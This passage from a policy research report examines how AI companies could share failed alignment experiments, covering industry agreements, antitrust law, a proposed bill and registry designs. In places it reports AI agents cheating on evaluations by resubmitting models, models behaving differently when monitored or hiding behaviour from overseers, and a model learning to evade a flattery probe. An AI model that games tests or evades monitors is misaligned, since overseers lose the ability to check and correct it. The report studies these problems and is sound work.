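| Ordinary training on example answers, for flattery | Closed 4.5–6% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when agents could use any method | One run each, on one small model |
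| Improving the score on a single test of resistance to hidden instructions | Closed 71% of the gap on that test, but 2% and −12% on two others | One team of agents |
| Using more training data | No clear benefit for most problems | Comparison of finished methods, not a controlled experiment |

The first result partly conflicts with Wen and colleagues' finding that agents did much better when each began in a different direction. In the August study, five agents with five different human ideas soon converged on the same kind of method. The two studies used different tasks, and the human researchers in the August study could not revise their ideas, so neither result is enough to show whether guidance helps.

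A complete log would be cheap to produce. Running five agents for the full 48 hours at about $4 an hour each costs $960, or roughly $6 per method, not counting the chips. The agents already write the record in a common format before each experiment, whereas eTOX had to pay people to copy and standardise old reports. Arcadia Impact's alignment team keeps similar records. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs of about 16 hours that produce a couple of hundred entries per run, each with a hypothesis and a result.

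Each entry would be weak evidence, though, because a half-hour run on a small model can't reliably show whether an idea would work at full scale. The Sonnet 4 result shows the same problem in the other direction. The log could also contain misleading results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

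Automated research could also make duplication more common. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods followed the same basic recipe from the published literature, so companies that give similar agents the same literature would probably get many of the same failures. Repeating those failures would hardly matter, because each would cost only a few dollars. Sharing would save more money on expensive follow-up tests, such as the one on Sonnet 4, and a company could run many of those without telling anyone.

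### What companies keep to themselves

The main account of unpublished safety work is a 2025 essay, *On closed-door AI safety research*. Its author, who was in the MATS research training programme, gathered public statements and asked current and former staff about their companies' practices. The author is confident that the leading companies keep some safety research private, but much less sure why.

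| Company | Source | Account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Calvin French-Owen, former employee | Most safety work is unpublished |
| OpenAI | Leo Gao, researcher | Most work relevant to extreme risks is published, though he may be unusually willing to ignore pressure |
| OpenAI | Steven Adler, former employee | Met resistance on several projects that drew attention to extreme risks |
| OpenAI | Unnamed former policy researcher | Approval has become harder, especially for a paper that describes a problem without a solution |
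| Google DeepMind | *Financial Times* report, April 2025 | Six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and several staff to convince |
| Anthropic | Two unnamed researchers | Staff are largely free to publish, but weigh the benefit against the effort |

This evidence is all anecdotal. The essay relies on people who had spoken publicly or were willing to answer, several of them are anonymous, and they give conflicting accounts of OpenAI. None of them says how much of the unpublished work consists of failed experiments. The remark about problems without solutions comes closest, because negative results often describe such problems.

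The essay suggests commercial reasons for secrecy. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or may not want to publish a technique it considers too expensive to use itself. For comparison, the essay cites interviews with people at self-driving car companies, some of whom saw safety data as a competitive advantage.

It also allows for innocent explanations, which the author thinks probably account for most unpublished work:

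- Writing a good paper takes time, and the results may be too minor or too close to routine engineering to justify it.
- Some findings would help people misuse AI or help competitors build more capable systems.
- Early results could cause a false alarm.
- Future models might learn bad behaviour by reading about it in their training data.

The first explanation applies especially to null results, because researchers who have abandoned an idea have little reason to spend weeks writing about it. The DeepMind team got around this by posting informal notes, and its April 2024 update had already included some negative results.

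### Has anyone measured duplicated failure in alignment?

The essay claims that secrecy makes companies repeat each other's safety research. It also claims that outside researchers, who have to guess what companies are doing, may repeat some work and neglect other questions because they assume a company is already studying them. Both claims are plausible, but neither the essay nor the studies described above estimate how much research is repeated or neglected.

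Published papers are becoming easier to compare. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes using an AI model to build a searchable index. Work on adding forum and blog posts, where many negative results appear, was still under way. Such an index could show when two groups had published the same failure, but it would miss failures that nobody wrote up.

A reader of the DeepMind post offered one possible case. In 2023 the reader's group compared simple ways of finding concepts inside a model. Linear probes classified text very well, and methods that learned without labels did less well. The results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and the reader thought in hindsight that a separate paper might have drawn more attention to them. The group had not tested sparse autoencoders, which were only just emerging. Even a separate paper might not have changed what DeepMind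 did two years later.

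## The Frontier Model Forum and the limits set by antitrust law

AI companies have one standing channel for warning each other about safety problems, through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading developers founded in July 2023 and still support. Its executive director told a congressional committee that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

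### The March 2025 agreement

All members of the Frontier Model Forum have signed an agreement to share information about the risks of advanced AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information.

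| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to break into a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, acting autonomously |

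A company that discovers a new type of jailbreak, for example, can share it with the other members in confidence. The Forum provides the legal terms and the technical system, which it says protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Before the agreement, the Forum had tried a simpler approach, helping to notify researchers working on the same problems at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected.

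By February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for handling biology and cybersecurity questions that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. The Forum says the exchange has helped members make their models safer, but it gives no figures for how much they shared or how quickly. It also doesn't say whether all six contributed, so outsiders can't tell how active the exchange is.

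The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies that are not members. Non-members include Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI and all start-ups, according to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law.

### Whether the agreement covers failed alignment methods

None of the three categories mentions failed methods or null results. Some failures would still qualify, depending on whether they leave a model that people use with a weakness. The Forum has not published rulings on particular cases, so this table applies its definitions to a few examples:

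| Finding | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Users can get around a safeguard in a released model | Yes, as a vulnerability |
| A model learns to hide its behaviour from the people monitoring it | Probably, as a vulnerability or a capability of concern |
| A training method strengthens bad tendencies, as researchers found with consistency training | Perhaps, if a company has used the method on a released model |
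| Sparse autoencoders detect harmful prompts less well than a simpler method | Probably not |
| A promising training method makes no measurable difference to a production model | Probably not |

The agreement therefore covers failures of the protections that companies rely on, but not most of the protections they tried and dropped. A researcher who sends a rival an improved safety protocol may mention earlier attempts that failed, but the agreement does not seem to require it.

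The companies have good reason to start by sharing vulnerabilities. A rival that learns of a jailbreak can fix the problem without changing its plans, as with toxicity data in drug development.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their findings that August.

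Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for behaviour such as flattery, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. It found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some flattery. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On questions designed to make a model invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made more mistakes.

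The tests showed each company which problems the other's training had not solved, including flattery, but not which remedies the other had tried and abandoned. Similarly, a chemist who tests a rival's finished drug can learn about its side effects but not about the compounds the rival discarded.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give third-party evaluators permanent employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Evaluators who worked inside several companies could notice that each had run the same failed experiment, though they would presumably have to keep that confidential.

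### Which agreements antitrust law forbids

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so companies have to worry about lawsuits even if the government approves of their conduct.

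A company that publishes a failed experiment on its own initiative, as Google DeepMind and Anthropic have done, runs almost no antitrust risk because it has made no agreement with a competitor. The risk begins when competitors agree to exchange results.

Joint safety research has led to antitrust trouble before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to delay fitting the controls to cars. The companies settled the same year without admitting the allegation.

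A good motive may not help either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because courts applying the rule of reason assess effects on competition, not whether competition is desirable.

Sharing failures is meant to help companies leave dead ends, and Krieger found that drug companies do drop projects after a close rival fails. Dropping a project is legal if each company decides for itself. But if two AI companies swapped results in March and both closed the same line of research in April, a plaintiff could claim that they had agreed to stop. The companies could reduce this risk by sharing finished results but not their plans.

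### Joint research in drugs and AI

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, extended to joint production in 1993, reduced the antitrust risk of joint research by requiring courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. The Act's definition of such a venture includes collecting and exchanging research information, which would describe a pool of failed experiments well.

Partners can also limit the damages they would owe by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement. A plaintiff who wins a lawsuit over the agreement can then recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. For a loss of $10 million, the partners would owe $10 million plus interest and costs, instead of $30 million plus costs.

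The same law applies to drug companies. C-Path's Alzheimer's database is fairly easy to defend because a neutral body holds it and it contains records of past trials, not prices or business plans. eTOX was a European project, so it also had to comply with EU competition law, which exempts many joint research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is 25% or less.

Paying competitors for news of dead ends, as firms do in Akcigit and Liu's scheme, would need more care. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug company may break antitrust law by paying a rival to delay bringing its product to market. A firm in the scheme would be paying for information, not for a delay, but it might have to convince a court of that.

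Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and the department answers in a business review letter. In July 2020 it told Lilly, Amgen, AstraZeneca and three other drug companies that it did not intend to challenge their plan to share information about factories and supplies for making antibody treatments for covid. During the pandemic it aimed to answer urgent health requests within a week of receiving the information it needed.

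These letters normally take months. Just Security's article argues that this is too slow for AI security, and that the 1984 Act will rarely help because researchers often need to cooperate quickly and without a formal contract. This argument is strong when a company has just discovered an attack, but weaker for failed alignment experiments, since a rival may still find a negative result useful months later and the companies would have time to sign an agreement and notify the government. Alignment research moves quickly, though, so a long delay would reduce the value of the shared results.

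### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

A similar concern arose in cybersecurity. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to tell competitors about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies responded with a joint statement that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing.

According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the statement covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against one. It gives no similar assurance to competitors who discuss prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

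The statement described how the agencies would act, but it could not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, under which companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information about cyber threats for security purposes. According to Just Security's article, the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain of it. The Act does not cover most AI risks.

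Mondaq applies the same distinction to AI. Discussing a model's vulnerabilities, malicious use, incidents or defensive techniques resembles sharing information about cyber threats. Discussing capabilities, release dates, spending on training or the pace of development comes closer to violating antitrust law.

The results of a failed alignment experiment are technical and include no pricing information. But a full report might describe an unreleased model, its capabilities and the computing power the company spent on it, and a rival could use these details to predict the company's next product. The report would be safer if the company ran the experiment on an openly available model or left those details out. Some results would be much less useful without them. The null result on Sonnet 4, for example, was informative mainly because it came from a production model.

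The companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The agencies have asked for public comments on a replacement.

### Whether AI safety needs an exemption

AI companies' cooperation on safety became a public issue in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

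Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, took a different view of the company's talks with Anthropic and Google. He said the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety and pointed to the airline industry as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Current and former officials were mostly sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq collected their statements:

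| Official | Position |
|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson, FTC chairman | Regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" |
| Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division | Existing law can accommodate safety cooperation, and any AI company with a concern would get a meeting |
| Jonathan Kanter, who previously ran that division | Legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it |
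| Lina Khan, former FTC chair | Existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products |

Ferguson used "moat-digging" to mean that the leading companies could use the rules to keep out new competitors. An exchange of negative results could have this effect even without an agreement to slow down. If six large companies shared thousands of failed experiments only with each other, a start-up would have to repeat many of them at its own expense. Opening the exchange to smaller companies would address much of this objection.

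The disagreement is partly about what the companies would do together. Kanter defended ordinary safety work, while the companies' request concerned an agreement to develop AI more slowly. Mondaq notes that each company is free to slow down on its own, but that a joint slowdown raises more serious questions because it could limit output. Sharing failed experiments is much closer to the ordinary safety work Kanter defended.

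The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about slowing the rollout of AI. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that they generally opposed a formal exemption but often wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Because the question was about rollout, the answers have little direct bearing on sharing research.

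Company lawyers may block an exchange even if the law permits it. Just Security's article cites a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that, without clearer rules, cautious lawyers would allow little contact between ordinary researchers at rival companies. It also quotes Meserole as saying that the Forum's members had been "fairly conservative" even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on theirs. They had not discussed how to counter it.

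This evidence has limits. The article comes from people who helped develop the idea behind a bill on the subject, and much of its account of the lawyers' concerns relies on private conversations. It also acknowledges that rivalry discourages cooperation. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, but did not argue for a particular bill.

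Antitrust law is therefore a plausible reason why researchers at different companies don't email each other about failures. It explains less about why companies leave so many failures unpublished, since any company could publish its own at little legal risk. Commercial secrecy and a lack of time or interest are probably more important reasons for that.

### What the Banks and Schiff bill would allow

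On 23 July 2026 U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Banks's office presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese efforts to copy American models. Google supports the bill.

Besides theft, weapons and attacks on infrastructure, the bill covers the risk that an AI system will substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, including by deceiving them. Companies could exchange information about that risk to analyse, test or reduce it. A failed attempt to train a model not to deceive its overseers would probably qualify, so the bill would cover some failed alignment work that the Forum's agreement leaves out. A failed attempt to reduce ordinary flattery probably would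 not qualify.

The bill sets several conditions:

- The companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of what they do serving other purposes.
- A company that receives information must use it only for that purpose and have reasonable internal controls on other uses.
- If someone sues, the company claiming the exemption must prove that it met the test.
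- The exemption does not allow companies to fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or exchange price or cost information.

The exclusive-purpose test could be hard to meet for an exchange meant to keep companies from repeating each other's failures. Companies would join partly to save money on research, and a plaintiff could argue that this was a substantial commercial purpose. The rule on internal controls would also be hard to follow. A researcher who learns that a training method does not reduce deception may use the finding to build a better commercial product, and it would be difficult to show that she had not.

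The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, but only if they first gave the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They could exchange information without giving notice. In either case, the department could ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the risks overall.

### What happened to it in the defence bill

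The sponsors' best chance of passing the measure in 2026 was to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In June, Representative Bob Latta had proposed an amendment with a similar exemption, according to a document from the House Rules Committee. The amendment would have denied protection to companies that the Attorney General or the FTC found were not acting in good faith.

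In July 2026, Latta and eight colleagues from both parties introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives, where it went to the Judiciary Committee.

In mid-September, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Banks and Schiff measure was now part of the defence bill, according to Claims Journal. A day later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had "sought" to add it, which leaves open whether they succeeded.

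Congress was close to releasing the final defence bill in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Party leaders had agreed to include three measures restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but it was still unclear whether the final text would include the antitrust exemption.

If the bill is left out, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters appear to want action on AI but that the new majority has not decided what form that action will take.

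### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September 2026 that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It does not seem to have launched by early December.

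*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted the federal government involved. Their model for the AI body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. The comparison is limited, because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to that authority, and a government agency approves its rules. The AI body would also lack government supervision, which can protect a self-regulator from antitrust claims.

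The fullest public account of the plans is a Chinese summary of The Information's report by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists four tasks for the body:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how companies report safety and security incidents;
- spell out what companies must do to keep their existing voluntary safety promises;
- accredit independent auditors.

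The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself, how it would divide that work with the US government's testing centre, or who could join. The group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry worried that the standards would keep competitors out, much as Ferguson had warned. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat.

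The four tasks do not include sharing failed research. Incident reporting is the closest, but it would cover things that went wrong with a model, such as a breach during a safety test. An alignment method that has no effect does not cause an incident, so companies could follow all the reported rules without disclosing any null results.

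## What an exchange of failed alignment experiments would need

Researchers have proposed several ways to collect failed alignment experiments. None seems to have become a working exchange, but the proposals identify problems that any exchange would face.

### Proposals so far

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes that researchers pre-register experiments by submitting their plans before running them, and that a journal promise to publish the results whatever they are. Scher hoped this would stop researchers from repeating each other's work. It might also help future AI systems that forecast how a model will behave, since they could read thousands of minor null results that no person has time for.

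Scher then decided against the idea. Somebody would have to check that each failed experiment had been done competently, and the people best able to do that may have better uses for their time. Researchers would get little credit for writing up a negative result if their peers did not respect the journal, and companies would still withhold some of their work. Scher suggested two easier steps: well-known researchers could argue publicly for publishing negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up.

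Nobody seems to have built the database. The nearest thing to the proposed journal is the Alignment Journal, announced in 2026 in *An alignment journal coming soon*. It pays its reviewers and is starting with mostly theoretical work. A reader asked whether it would accept papers based on an experiment's design, regardless of the results. One of the editors thought this was probably a low priority, because theoretical research suffers less from publication bias than psychology or economics. The journal doesn't yet plan to publish replications either. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, it first invited selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

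In *Ethics Nexus*, Albert (2025) proposed a charity that would hold companies' safety research and control who could read it. Contributors would place each paper in one of four tiers, from public to "protected", which the charity would usually open only to the leading AI companies. The charity could move a paper to a more restricted tier but could not make it more widely available without permission. A company could delay sharing a finding for 6 to 18 months, or contribute anonymously. Members that contributed little could lose access.

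The plan was to cut duplicated safety research by 30% within two years, and to measure the change through surveys and an analysis of publications. The change would be difficult to measure, because nobody knows how much duplication there is now and publications would not show unpublished failures. Albert also expected work on actual alignment techniques to fall into the two most restricted tiers, which universities would not normally see. The charity does not seem to have launched.

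*More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* suggests a live database of the state of research on each topic and a tracker of how many people are working on each approach and how much time they spend on it. The tracker would help a team with a negative result find the people who need it. Guerra and colleagues identified the difficulty of finding such people as an obstacle to selling news of failed drugs. But companies would be reluctant to list their current projects, and exchanging plans carries more antitrust risk than exchanging finished results.

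### How alignment experiments differ from drug trials

| | Drug trial | Alignment experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The first participant enrols | A researcher runs some code |
| Measure of success | An outcome the sponsor registers in advance | One or more tests, which the team may change along the way |
| Outsiders who know about it | Patients, hospitals, regulators | Often nobody |
| Duty to report | Set by law for many trials | None |
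| Cost of repeating it | About $13 million for an average phase II trial | From a few dollars to many thousands |

A results registry works partly because a trial has a definite start, a main outcome and a due date for its results. An alignment researcher may try 40 variations of a training method in a week and switch to a better test halfway through. Readers would struggle to find anything useful in a registry that required a record of every variation, but if it required only the final version, a team could leave out the attempts that failed. Some of the work is also exploratory, with no hypothesis to register.

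Auditors could list thousands of clinical trials with overdue results because sponsors had registered them when they began. A failed alignment experiment may exist only as files on a company's computers, so an auditor could not tell what was missing. Drug companies also have to certify that they have met the registry's requirements when they apply for approval, whereas AI companies in the United States don't need a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

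Journals can also put pressure on researchers. Registrations of drug trials jumped in 2005, when leading medical journals' policy of publishing only registered trials took effect. Jess Riedel, a managing editor of the Alignment Journal, thinks preventing selective reporting would require compulsory pre-registration, which depends on journals acting together. The medical journals did this, but alignment journals would have less influence because researchers can publish on forums and company blogs instead.

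Failed alignment experiments can also be harder to interpret. A method may be sound but the code faulty. *Principles for meta science and AI safety replications*, a plan for a team that would repeat published safety experiments, accepts that a replication may fail because the replicators made a mistake. An effect may also appear only under certain conditions, such as when researchers train a small model on large batches of examples.

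Some results don't carry over from one model to another. *Replication of Koorndijk (2025)*, a blog post, retested a claim that a language model changes its behaviour when it has reason to think it is being monitored. The replicator found a larger effect than the original study. But 14 of the 16 models tested almost never complied with the requests, whatever the conditions. In the other two, the effect reversed when the replicator removed the text about how the model was trained. Replacing certain labels in the prompt with meaningless ones also shrank or removed the effect in most models, so the models may have been responding to familiar words. Other findings seem more robust. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers, the best method for reducing deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

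Suppose a company thinks a method has a 30% chance of working on its own model, then learns that it failed on a rival's. Suppose that methods which would work on its own model fail on the rival's 50% of the time, and methods which would not work fail there 90% of the time. The chance then falls to:

(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.15 / 0.78 ≈ 19%

In the earlier drug example, one failure cut the chance from 30% to 15%. If the rival's experiment was so careless that even a good method would have failed 80% of the time, the chance falls only to about 28%, so learning of the failure is nearly useless.

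Alignment researchers can often check a rival's failure much more easily than drug companies can. If the experiment used an openly available model and the team shares its code, anyone can rerun it. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* warns that published code is often incomplete or uses different settings from the paper. But once a team has replicated a result, testing it on a new model can take a single command.

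One weakness of Akcigit and Liu's payment scheme is that it relied on firms being able to prove their dead ends. Cheap reruns would help by exposing invented results, but they would not reveal that the first team had not tuned its method properly, because they would fail in the same way.

### When a failure is worth recording

Writing a record takes time, so it is only worthwhile if it saves other people more. Let n be the number of other teams that would otherwise run the experiment, q the chance that the record stops each of them, C the cost of the experiment and W the cost of the record. The record pays for itself if:

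n × q × C > W

Suppose two other teams would try the same experiment, a record of its failure has a 25% chance of stopping each, and writing the record costs $500 of a researcher's time. On average, the record then saves money only if the experiment costs more than $1,000. The figures below are invented, except the first, which is roughly what each automated attempt in the August study cost.

| Experiment | Cost | Expected saving | Worth a $500 record? |
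|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour test by an AI agent | $6 | $3 | No |
| Small replication of a published result | $3,000 | $1,500 | Yes |
| Test on a company's production model | $50,000 | $25,000 | Yes |

*Negative Result Repository* describes a prototype store of failed experiments for AI agents. In a session of 21 experiments, at least three were redundant, because the agent kept increasing the same training setting and failing for the same reason. Checking the store would have saved two experiments and about two minutes of computing. Such records are worthwhile only if the agents write them automatically with almost no overhead.

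The formula leaves out the harm done when a misleading record puts someone off a good method. It also assumes that teams would repeat the experiment, and there is little evidence for that. A reader of the replication plan asked for a recent case in which an early replication would have saved other researchers significant work. The team's founder named an older paper from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The paper's authors later admitted that parts of it were misleading, but the founder did not show how much later work it had misdirected.

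Another reader thought companies probably test important methods privately before adopting them. The founder doubted this but could not know. If the reader is right, several companies may be separately finding the same failures, including the expensive ones most worth sharing. Companies are also likely to guard these results most closely, since tests on production models can show how those models work.

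### What could go wrong with sharing

A list of safeguards that don't work could help people who want to get past them. An attacker learns little from the failure of a filter that a company never used. If the filter protects a product, the failure is a vulnerability, and the company should share it only privately until it has fixed the problem. TAIRC's *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* proposes delaying publication only if it would expose a live security weakness, break privacy or licensing obligations, or create a foreseeable risk that nobody could yet reduce. But a company may not know that a rival still uses a method the company has abandoned. Showing the record to other developers before publishing it would reduce the risk of exposing a rival's product.

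Scher worried that leaving out dangerous topics could also expose them, because a novice could look for gaps in an otherwise complete registry or notice that a researcher had registered an experiment and never reported it. But Scher thought the argument about gaps went too far, because it would count against any clear overview of the field.

Failed alignment methods can also help competitors build more capable models, since a training method that fails to make a model more honest might still make it better at programming. Albert expects research on alignment techniques to reveal the most about a company, because describing a technique often means describing how the company designs and trains its models. A contributor could withhold details of the training data and computing power, but the result would then be harder to judge.

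Publishing a failure can be embarrassing. If a company reports that a method did not stop its model from deceiving users, a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer may treat the report as an admission that the model deceives users. Removing the company's name would help only a little. Few companies train the largest models, so a rough description of a model could identify its owner, as a strain of rat probably identified AstraZeneca in eTOX.

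Researchers seem to favour sharing null results. *The benefits of sharing null results* reports a survey in which 98% of researchers saw benefits in sharing them and 85% of 11,069 called it somewhat or very important. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer, and company managers and lawyers might answer differently.

Sharing failed alignment experiments raises a concern that has no equivalent in drug development. Language models learn from internet text, so a public list of failed safeguards could end up in the training data of the models that researchers are trying to control. A later model might learn which monitoring methods fail to detect deception, and might also pick up bad behaviour by reading about it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that the way people write about AI can be self-fulfilling, making models more aligned or more misaligned.

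A registry could add a fixed marker to every page so that developers could filter the pages out of their training data, but this works only if every developer cooperates. Requiring readers to log in would be safer. Blocking AI systems entirely would exclude some of the main readers, because AI agents now run many alignment experiments. Instead, agents could be allowed to look up the records during a task, provided developers didn't train on them. This would keep the information out of later models, but an agent that had a reason to misuse it could still do so.

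Sharing could also lead researchers to work on the same things. Scher thought the effect might go either way, since people may copy each other but may also avoid all trying the same bad idea first. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, each AI agent got a slightly different starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and all the agents shared their findings on one forum. Nobody can assign starting points to rival companies, but a funder could assign different ones to the teams it supports.

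### A minimum record

Alignment researchers have no agreed format for reporting a failure. The table below is a sketch of a minimum record, filled in for an invented experiment on flattery. The team trains a linear probe to detect flattery from a model's internal activity, then penalizes the model during training whenever the probe detects it.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Penalising the flattery that a probe detects will make the model flatter users less |
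| Model | An openly available model with 8 billion parameters |
| Method | Trained a probe on 2,000 labelled replies, then trained the model with a penalty based on the probe's score; tried five penalty strengths; code attached |
| Effort spent | One researcher for three weeks, 40 training runs, $2,400 of computing |
| Baseline | Without the penalty, the model flattered users in 42% of 1,000 test conversations; with a simple instruction to be frank, 31% |
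| Result | 39% with the best penalty strength; the probe's average score fell by 90% |
| Best explanation | The model learned to flatter in ways the probe does not detect |
| Confidence | 85% that this version would fail on similar models, 50% that it would fail on a much larger one |

The penalty appears to have reduced flattery by three percentage points. If each figure comes from a separate sample of 1,000 conversations, the standard error of the difference is:

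√(0.42 × 0.58 / 1,000 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The 95% range therefore runs from an increase of about one point to a reduction of about seven. This is a null result, though the penalty might still have a small benefit. But a simple instruction reduced flattery by 11 points and took almost no effort, so another team would have little reason to try this version of the method. Without that baseline, readers could not tell whether a reduction of up to seven points was worth pursuing.

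The fall in the probe's score helps explain the failure. The experiment resembles a trial of a drug that acted on its target but did not help the patients. A registry record of such a trial may not mention the effect on the target. If the score had not changed, the most likely explanation would be a bug or a weak penalty, and the experiment would be poor evidence against the idea. Because the score did fall, another team might try updating the probe while the model trains, so that the model cannot easily evade it.

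The effort entry gives readers some idea of how thorough the team was, which partly addresses Scher's concern about competence. The confidence entry separates the result from its relevance to larger models. Other researchers could later check the estimates against new experiments and learn whose judgement to trust.

A researcher with good notes might fill in the form in an hour. AI agents could fill it in automatically, but someone would have to check their records. In the August study, an AI monitor checked them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* suggests that the monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents still tended to reveal it in their written reasoning, but warns that future models may not do so.

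### A public registry

Universities, non-profits and independent researchers would be the main contributors to a public registry. Some already publish their failures without one. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, by an independent researcher on sabbatical, describes abandoned projects that others could still learn from. Contributors would get some credit and could hope that others would share their failures in return. Company teams might add experiments on open models, like the sparse autoencoder results that Google DeepMind posted.

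An earlier wiki, the *Anti Publication Bias Registry*, relied on the same goodwill. It was for experiments related to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Researchers could record an experiment before they knew the result and change the description later. This let them improve the design but could also introduce bias, although readers could check the edit history.

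A voluntary registry could fail because few people use it. ClinicalTrials.gov is backed by law and still lacks many failed trials. An alignment registry would probably collect cheap experiments from people who risk little by sharing them, and miss the expensive tests inside companies. A reader who searched for a method and found nothing could not tell whether nobody had tried it or nobody had reported it.

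Compulsory pre-registration would reduce this problem for anyone who wanted to publish in a journal that required it, but not for a company with no plans to publish.

### A closed pool

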